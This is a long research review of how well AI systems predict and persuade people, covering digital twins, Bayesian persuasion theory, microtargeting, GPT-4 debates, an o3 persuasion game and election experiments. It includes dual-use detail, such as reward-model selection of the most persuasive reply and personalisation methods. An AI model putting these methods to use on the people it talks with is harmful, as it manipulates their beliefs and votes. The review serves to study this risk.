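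These predictions can probably improve without a more capable general model. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). On studies left out of the training data, their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% more closely than before this training. The same ability has harmful uses. Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 which social media posts were likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone choose the most damaging one from an existing set.

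### Predicting how one person responds

The best-known attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) as a "foundation model of human cognition". They further trained a Llama model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Given a description of the task and what a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts that participant's next choice. It predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than nearly all the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

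Critics mostly accept Centaur's predictions but dispute what they mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of the two-step task, a game in which each first choice usually leads to a particular one of two further stages, where a second choice may earn a reward. Some players plan ahead using what they know about how the stages connect, while others repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

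Mechanisms matter even to a persuader who only wants good predictions, because a model that has learned surface regularities is more likely to fail in new situations, which are common in persuasion. Centaur's predictions are also less accurate than the headlines suggest. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* puts its average error on the two-step task at 0.51, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, this corresponds to a typical probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

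In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate 1,052 Americans with a language model. They interviewed each person for two hours, gave the model the transcript, and had it predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone gave the same answer to 80% of the questions both times, a score of 85% means the simulation matched their answers on 68% of the questions.

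*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and answers as that person would. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, which had taken nearly two and a half hours to complete. They then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, on subjects from hiring by algorithm to sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, which the researchers compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

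The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a language model given no information about the person than to the person's own. They showed more trust in others, a more relaxed attitude to technology and more knowledge than the real people's answers. The twins performed worst on politics and on questions where one answer looks more respectable, which could limit their use in political campaigns. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate views. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT, perhaps because Centaur's underlying Llama model was weaker.

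The same twins had scored much better in an earlier test, matching people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own from one session to the next. This is similar to the 85% in Park and colleagues' study. But the earlier test used well-known experiments and surveys, which a language model may have read about in training. Peng and colleagues saw this happen when their twins showed a strong preference for default options in a classic experiment and none in a newly designed one. It's therefore hard to know how much of Park and colleagues' 85% reflects knowledge of the person, especially as the interview transcripts are not public.

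### Why averages are easier than individuals

An AI system can predict a population's average opinion accurately even if it predicts each person's opinion poorly. Suppose half of a population rates its support for a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70. A model that predicts 50 for everyone gets the average right but is off by 20 points for each person.

More generally, person i's answer to question j has three parts:

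y(i,j) = m(j) + d(i,j) + e(i,j)

Here m(j) is the average answer to question j, d(i,j) is how far person i reliably differs from that average, and e(i,j) is noise that would change if somebody asked again next week. Across a large group, d(i,j) and e(i,j) average out to zero, so a good estimate of m(j) is enough to predict the group's average answer. But m(j) is the same for everyone, so it doesn't help tell people apart on a single question. That depends on d(i,j), and the noise limits how well any system could do, however much information it had.

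Language models learn from text by enormous numbers of people, which is a good source for modeling a person's mind. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4 can predict average answers to personality questions from an astrology textbook, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the questions measure anything about individuals.

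The equation also helps explain why studies seem to disagree. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across many questions for each person, so a simulation could score well by agreeing with statements that most people accept. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, which removes that advantage. Their measure better reflects what a persuader needs to know when choosing whom to approach.

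Predicting how a particular person will react to a particular message is harder still. Nobody can observe one person both hearing and not hearing an argument for the first time, so a model has little direct evidence to learn from. The nearest substitute is an interaction effect, a difference in how much the same message moves different kinds of people, and GPT-4 predicts these poorly. *The AI interviewer* reports that when one team repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Hewitt and colleagues' predictions were also much less accurate for differences between demographic groups than for overall effects.

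### Tracking beliefs during a conversation

A persuader can watch how people react during a conversation, so it doesn't have to predict them from their past. Most experiments on persuasion ask for people's views only before and after the attempt. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages, and at the end. GPT-5 took the side opposite the participant's.

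Eighty-four people discussed whether social media are making people stupid, and their ratings fell into two patterns. Forty-four people shifted by about 4 points on average. The other 40 shifted by about 44 points, mostly early on, then drifted partly back. The overall average shift of about 23 points describes neither group. Moore and colleagues had told their software to look for two groups, and they say the split mostly reflects how far people moved in total, so it may not correspond to two real types of listener.

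They then built a simulated listener. It stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which is a set of statements with probabilities attached and links showing how belief in one affects belief in another. Before the conversation, a language model lists up to four beliefs that bear on the proposition. For the social media example, one might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. A second language model estimates how likely each combination of beliefs is, which fixes the strength of the links. The researchers also set how strongly the listener holds the proposition at the start, and whether logic, emotion or authority sways it most. Each message from the persuader then goes through three steps:

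1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. For each claim it judges which beliefs the claim bears on, how relevant it is to them, how far it helps the persuader's side and what kind of appeal it makes.
2. The program updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes the listener's reply from the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

The second step uses ordinary arithmetic. For each claim and each belief it touches, the program calculates

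f = (φ/3) × w  and  u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where φ is the force of the claim for this kind of listener, w is its relevance to the belief (from 0 to 1), and p is how far it supports the persuader's goal (also from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral). If u is positive, the program multiplies the probability of every state in which the belief is true by 1 + f×u. If u is negative, it divides by 1 + f×|u|. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

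If a listener thinks it 50% likely that short videos reduce attention span, a claim with f = 0.5 and p = 0.9 gives u = 0.8 and multiplies the odds by 1.4, which raises that belief to about 58%. The listener might be 80% sure that social media make people stupid if short videos do reduce attention span, and 40% sure if they don't. Their confidence that social media make people stupid then rises only from 60% to about 63%. A strong argument about one belief changes confidence in the conclusion only a little, because the conclusion also depends on other things.

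Moore and colleagues compared this listener with ordinary language models playing the same part. GPT-5.4 rated how human each conversation looked on a 100-point scale, giving the Bayesian listener 81, real people 80 and the ordinary models about 64. A language model may be a poor judge of what is human, so another of their tests is more convincing. They replaced the persuader, GPT-5, with a program that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". The ordinary models' beliefs shifted more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments, in one case from 3% to 92%. The Bayesian listener's beliefs shifted less than they did in response to GPT-5.

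Training a persuader on simulated people would be cheaper than paying for millions of real conversations, but these failures mean that a system trained on ordinary language models could learn tricks that would not work on people. When the listener was an ordinary language model, the repeating program ranked first or second among six persuaders, ahead of most of the leading commercial models, but it came last with the Bayesian listener.

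The Bayesian listener still does not model any particular person. When the researchers started it from real participants' beliefs and compared the outcomes, its average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary models and 0.151 when the prediction was the response of another participant who had begun with similar beliefs. The gaps are small, the test covered one proposition, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot. On this evidence, the simulation predicts someone's reaction about as well as the reaction of a stranger with similar opinions does. The simulation also leaves out trust in the speaker and threats to a person's identity, which often matter a good deal in arguments.

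### Brain recordings

Some systems can decode language from brain activity. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct the gist of stories people were hearing. Each participant first listened to stories in the scanner for about 16 hours so that the decoder could learn how their brain responded. A decoder trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance, and participants could stop their own decoder from working by silently telling themselves a different story. Later work has cut the training time to about an hour, and surgical implants can decode attempted speech more accurately. All of these methods need special equipment and a willing participant, whereas deployed chatbots learn about people from what they type, say or upload, and from any records the operator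 has kept.

### What more data about a person adds

Peng and colleagues' study gives the clearest measure of how much a language model gains from having more information about a person, because they built several versions of each twin. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average error, where the error is the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the twin answered 6 and the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, the twin would score 0.83.

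| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general are like. Fourteen demographic facts add a little, and the other answers add almost nothing, since the difference between 0.746 and 0.748 could easily be due to chance. The other answers do help to rank people against each other, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, so the twins had enough text. A year later, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins still do not replicate the views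 of the people they are modelled on.

More data helps most when it bears directly on the question. The full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 for how much people felt they lacked control, probably because the personality tests had asked about something similar. Interviews may also be more informative than questionnaires. Park and colleagues' simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own when asked again if the simulations used the interviews, and about 71% as well if they used only demographic facts. This gain is much bigger than the one Peng and colleagues found, though the doubts about overlap between the interviews and the survey apply here too.

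Current systems can therefore often work out who someone is and estimate what similar people tend to think, but they can rarely identify how that person differs from the rest. Unlike the twins, an assistant may have months of someone's questions and worries, along with their reactions to its earlier answers. Questionnaire studies can't show how much that would add. An assistant can also ask people what they think and why, as a good canvasser does, and many will tell it.

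## Does knowing the listener make an AI more persuasive?

Even perfect knowledge of a listener helps a persuader only if it changes what the persuader should say. Economists have a simple theory of when that happens, which shows what to look for in the experiments.

### What knowing the listener is worth in theory

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a persuader can influence someone who is fully rational, is never lied to and knows the persuader's motives. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome.

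With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when a result is incriminating, she puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

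There is a strict limit on this kind of influence. The judge's estimate ends at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40, so it still averages 30%. This must be true of any rational listener. If the judge could predict that the evidence would raise her estimate on average, she would already have raised it. A persuader can therefore only spread her beliefs out, so that they reach the point where she acts as often as possible. Suppose someone starts with a belief of p and acts only when it reaches a higher level, t. If the persuader gets them to t with probability q, their average belief is at least q × t. Since that average has to equal p,

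q ≤ p/t

which for the judge gives 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

Now imagine a whole population that starts at 0.3. Half of these people act once their belief reaches 0.4, and the other half only at 0.8. A persuader who knows each person's threshold can win over 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the easier half and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the harder half. A persuader who has to send everybody the same signal does worse:

| Signal | People who act at 0.4 | People who act at 0.8 | Average |
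|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all, aimed at 0.4 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Same for all, aimed at 0.8 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Fitted to each person | 75% | 37.5% | 56.25% |

Mixing the two common signals doesn't help. At a belief of 0.4, half the population is persuaded, and at 0.8 everyone is, so the share persuaded is never more than 1.25 times the belief. Since the belief averages 0.3, the average share persuaded can't exceed 37.5%.

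In this example, knowing the listener raises the persuader's success rate by half. Compared with a common signal aimed at the 0.8 threshold, the whole gain comes from the half of listeners who are easier to persuade, because they no longer get stronger evidence than they need. The gain shrinks when listeners are more alike. With thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55, fitted signals would persuade 60.6% of listeners and a common signal 54.5%.

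The gain also depends on how well the persuader can tell people apart. If the persuader guesses whether each person's threshold is 0.4 or 0.8 and is right with probability a, average success is

18.75% + 37.5% × a

A persuader who is right about the listener half the time does no better than with the common signal, and one who is right three quarters of the time wins about 47%. Mistakes hurt the persuader because a signal designed for a listener who acts at 0.4 never persuades one who acts only at 0.8. Similarly, in Robertson's version of the prosecutor example, the judge minds losses more than she values equal gains, and a prosecutor who underestimates how much more cannot persuade her.

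The theory covers only listeners who understand where their information comes from and respond to it rationally (see Kamenica's later review, 2019). Real listeners seldom know what a persuader has left out, so a persuader can also shift their average belief. We can't use the example to predict the size of effects in experiments, but it suggests that personalisation helps only if people differ in what persuades them and the persuader can tell how they differ.

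### Messages fitted to a profile

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that people differ enough for targeting to work, though chatbots didn't write the advertisements it used. The researchers first tested many video advertisements for and against two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. Then they showed more than 5,000 participants the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one the model had picked based on one to four personal characteristics.

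MIT News' *Study* reports that targeting by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement, but that adding more characteristics brought no further benefit. The 70% is a relative gain, so if the best single advertisement shifted opinion by 2 points, the targeted ones would shift it by 3.4. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies in the study and was smaller in a second campaign scenario. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see who bought its product and adjust its targeting, while political campaigns find it much harder to learn how voters responded.

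In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), participants described themselves before reading a message by GPT-4 about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. For some participants, GPT-4 immediately wrote a message fitted to between one and nine of their attributes, and for others it wrote one fitted to false attributes. The rest read a general message meant to persuade anyone. Compared with a control group, the fitted messages shifted opinion by 4.83 points on average, the general ones by 6.20 and the ones based on false attributes by 3.12. The difference between fitted and general messages could be due to chance, as could the 0.13-point difference made by each additional attribute.

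On NATO, messages written for the reader's real profile shifted opinion by 5.62 points and messages written for a false one by 0.96, so accurate information mattered. Yet the general message did best, at 8.37. Writing for a profile may have led GPT-4 to replace its strongest argument with one that suited a stereotype, and an accurate profile made up for only part of the loss. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest something similar, noting that training on human feedback can push a model towards the most common view within each group. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the best case for a policy may not depend on who hears it. They tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and think future systems might do better.

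*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes two experiments that compared a generic message, a microtargeted message and interactive chats. These mostly shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalisation nor interaction clearly improved on the generic message. One of the chats used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. It had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration, and according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), it was often the least effective method. This is surprising because deep canvassing, which relied on a similar idea, succeeded in Florida. A text chat with a machine may lack whatever made those doorstep conversations work. A larger study in *Science* in 2025 found that dialogue helped, but tailoring arguments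 to age or politics added a negligible boost, as PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports.

### Matching a message to personality or morals

Psychological profiles have produced more encouraging results than demographic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective marketing, health and political messages matched to people's personality, politics or moral values. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent benefit from matching political advertisements to personality. It estimates that about 2,490 more people in every 100,000 would find an advertisement persuasive if it matched their personality than if it had a typical mismatch.

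That estimate counts people whose rating of an advertisement's persuasiveness crosses the middle of a five-point scale, and people may rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. It also compares a good match with a poor one. Hackenburg and Margetts's results suggest that a poorly matched message can do worse than a general one, so doing better than a poor match doesn't show that a persuader gains anything by collecting personal data. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed data from a study of personalised advertisements and found that people differed hugely in how persuasive they found the advertisements. Differences between advertisements were smaller, but still much bigger than the effect of personalisation, so a campaign with a limited budget would probably gain more by finding a better advertisement. Still, the advantage of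 a good match seems robust. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that it remained even when people saw pop-up warnings.

A 2026 experiment in *Scientific Reports* tested whether a chatbot's recommendations are more persuasive when they appeal to the listener's moral values. According to the Italian blog beppegrillo.it, people received the same recommendation with arguments that fitted their values either more or less closely. The researchers used moral foundations theory, which explains moral disagreements by the different weight people give to a few basic values. People found the closer match more convincing and were willing to pay more for the recommended service, especially if they had firm political views.

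They were also more likely to feel that the chatbot had understood them, and this feeling made the recommendation more effective. If that is right, an AI might benefit from appearing to know its listener even when its model of them is crude. But this experiment, too, compared closer matches with poorer ones, so it can't show whether moral matching works better than giving everyone the single best argument.

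### GPT-4 in debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human persuaders with and without personal data. The researchers gave 900 people an opponent, a topic and a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half the conditions the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

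Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had personal data about participants, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between people without such data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This means that when one of the two persuaders did better, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. Without personal data, the odds for GPT-4 were 22% higher than in the same human debates, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with personal data than without it.

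The paper originally stated that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without, and this became one of the best-known findings in favour of AI personalisation. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. Personal data raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. If personal data made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The corrected result is consistent with either a large benefit from personalisation or none.

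Other details suggest that this was a limited test of what an AI could do with personal information. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, which left little space to adapt an argument. Its writing style was very similar with and without personal data, although the content may have differed. On topics where people tend to hold strong opinions, even the difference in persuasiveness between personalised GPT-4 and human opponents was not statistically significant.

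### Persuading without working out what people think

An AI without a profile of its listener could still learn during a conversation what the listener knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, does this. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. The researchers studied a demanding form of it, which they call planning theory of mind, where that understanding is used to plan how to change somebody's choice.

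In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Each proposal affects three things. In a scenario about AI policy, these are the safety and control of language models, the speed of development and public trust. That makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows every one, but the target is missing four. If the persuader wants proposal A, the game has this structure:

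- The target starts out preferring C.
- If it learned all the facts, it would prefer B.
- If it learns two particular facts and not the others it is missing, it will choose A.

For example, a target who likes fast development and safety will switch from C to A on learning that A speeds development up and C reduces safety. But if the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the target will choose B. The persuader therefore can't win by saying nothing or by revealing everything. Choosing facts at random rarely works either. Two of the nine facts are helpful, two are harmful and five make no difference. A persuader who picks one at random n times, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

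P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed part is the chance of including both helpful facts if both harmful ones are avoided. P is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5%.

Each experiment had two conditions. Persuaders in one could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other they had to ask or infer it. Moore and colleagues report how often the target chose the persuader's proposal:

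| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: a programmed bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Experiment 2: people with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Experiment 3: people with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| | Shown | 94% | 54% |

The bot in Experiment 1 answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only facts could change its choice. When persuaders could not see what the bot knew and valued, humans asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. o3 often revealed more than the two facts the bot needed to hear, and it did no better than chance. When o3 could see what the bot knew and valued, it won about three times as often as people did. It could work out which facts to reveal once it had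 this information, but was poor at getting the information itself.

People then replaced the bot as targets. In Experiment 2 they played a character with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those values. In Experiment 3 they chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. When o3 could not see what the targets knew or valued, it now asked only 0.4 questions per game in Experiment 2 and 0.6 in Experiment 3, while still revealing four or five facts. This approach had failed with the bot, but o3 persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did.

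To find out why, Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In Experiment 2, with knowledge and values hidden, o3 would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, but it persuaded people in 51%. Across that experiment, people made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time and a better one the rest of the time, so they weren't simply making mistakes. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot kept its original choice, but people could go along with the persuader without losing anything. People also volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 had less need to ask.

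In Experiment 3, persuaders could change what people valued as well as what they knew. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. The researchers suggest that people tolerated the large number of facts and may even have been persuaded by the number itself. That would fit with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence that AI's advantage over expert humans came from rapidly supplying more information.

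The comparisons between o3 and people have weaknesses. Moore and colleagues dropped more than half the games in Experiments 2 and 3, mostly because the target hadn't initially chosen the proposal that best fitted their values. o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when o3 could see the target's knowledge and values. The 94% in Experiment 3 is 17 wins in 18 games. o3's failure with the bot might also come from trouble planning over several steps or adjusting to an unusually unhelpful partner, and later models may not have the same problem.

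Even so, Experiment 3 is some of the best evidence that knowing the listener can help an AI a great deal. o3 won 43% of games when the information was hidden and 94% when it was shown. The difference is not statistically significant when the researchers include games they had excluded, so the true effect may be much smaller. But unlike age or education, the information in this experiment was directly about the choice the person had to make.

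### Thin data or a weak method?

Two things could plausibly explain why personalisation has added so little in most of these studies. People may mostly respond to the same arguments, in which case even a perfect model of each listener would be of limited use. Or they may differ a good deal, but the studies gave the models too little information and time to detect the differences. In the earlier example, the first explanation corresponds to thresholds that are close together, and the second to thresholds that differ but that the persuader can't tell apart.

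The first explanation fits Coppock's claim that persuasive information moves everyone about equally. It also fits the finding that adding attributes brought no benefit, whether a model trained on thousands of responses chose the advertisements or GPT-4 wrote the messages. An AI that doesn't know which argument will work on someone can also try many. It can produce extra arguments with almost no effort, and o3's results suggest that people often forgive the ones that fail. So knowing the listener should matter most when the persuader has room for only one short message, or when a wrong argument does serious damage.

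Several features of the studies support the second explanation. Most used basic demographic facts, which had barely helped digital twins predict individual answers. Many tested a single message, and the debates lasted only minutes. The models were mostly versions of GPT-4, which is several generations old. A chatbot without a profile can also adapt to what a person writes, so an experiment that adds a profile measures only what the profile contributes beyond the conversation. Such an experiment could find no benefit from the profile even if adapting to the listener was a large part of why the conversation was persuasive.

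The evidence now favours the first explanation for facts such as age, education and party, and knowing only these will probably make a chatbot little more persuasive. There is hardly any evidence on what an assistant could do with months of someone's conversations.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying only what the model knows about the listener, while keeping the model, the topics and the amount of text the same. Some participants would talk to a chatbot that had their own long conversation history, some to one with a stranger's history, and some to one with no history. If a person's own history made the chatbot more persuasive than either alternative, and more of it increased the effect, thin data would probably explain the earlier results. If it made no difference even in long conversations, personalisation itself would probably be weak. The group with no history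 is needed because a stranger's history might make the chatbot less persuasive, as false profiles did for GPT-4.

Such an experiment would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point advantage, assuming individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. Salvi and colleagues had 150 in each of their two GPT-4 groups.

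## How persuasive is AI compared with people, and why?

Until 2025, AI and people were about equally persuasive in most experiments that compared them. In larger experiments since then, AI has been clearly more persuasive in typed conversation, even compared with people who persuade for a living. Most of this advantage seems to come from how much information an AI can fit into a conversation.

### The years of parity

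In *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), Huang and Wang combined the results of 121 experiments, which had about 54,000 participants in total, and found that AI agents were about as persuasive as humans overall. Their review covered virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, but it was published too early to include much on modern chatbots.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. Its search ran up to May 2025 and kept seven of 112 studies, with 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual results vary). The pooled g was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.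 On a 0–100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, AI's lead would be half a point, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3 points.

That average covers very different experiments. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks from writing pro-vaccination messages to steering people's answers in a quiz. About three quarters of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When the researchers analysed model, format and topic together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated six quantities from 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may fit noise. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

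The format of the experiments may still explain why AI and people came out about equally persuasive. Seven of the 12 estimates compare single written messages, and a person with enough time can write as long a message as an AI can. Two more come from the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, who limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at each stage. Writing faster than people gives an AI little advantage in either format. The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) allowed open conversation, and AI was more persuasive there than people who had a cash incentive.

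### What makes an AI more persuasive

Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. They published the results in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for an assigned side, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

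The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the persuasive effect:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 for GPT-4o, 3.6 for GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 |
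| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The gains come from separate comparisons, so they can't simply be added together. The finding that conversation helps conflicts with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which found no clear advantage for interactive chats over one generic message. Its experiments were much smaller, and a 3-point difference is easy to miss in a small sample.

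To measure the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training, further training that shapes how the finished model behaves. A tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. Among commercial models, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger. It was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is probably the same size. The most likely reason is a change in post-training, though OpenAI doesn't disclose its training methods in detail.

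One simple form of post-training for persuasion uses a reward model. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted shift. With the reward model, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made it almost no more persuasive.

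The most effective of eight sets of instructions told the model to supply facts and evidence, and produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than that basic prompt, as did those based on moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

The researchers used a statistical model to find the most effective combinations of all these features, and estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed with the statement. The AI averaged 22 fact-checkable claims in those conversations, compared with about six in the typical conversation.

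### AI in three national elections

Policy statements are easier to argue about than famous politicians. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The American experiment included 2,306 people and ran in late August and early September 2024 (404 Media, *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*). Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

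Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference. The chatbots influenced opponents of the candidate they promoted more than supporters. Science in Poland reports that the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. David Rand, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. Coppock and colleagues measured an effect of about 1.2 points for such advertisements, though a three-round chat takes more of a voter's time than a television ad.

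Human campaigners have matched the American result when researchers measured their effect immediately, as in the early campaign contacts that Kalla and Broockman examined, but most of that effect had disappeared by election day. The AI effect may last somewhat longer, since Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of it remained after a month.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). About one in ten respondents there changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. A related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of 10 points or more. The Massachusetts result is roughly what experience with human persuasion would predict, because campaigns have always had more success with ballot measures than with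 well-known candidates. It isn't clear why Canada and Poland differed so much from the United States.

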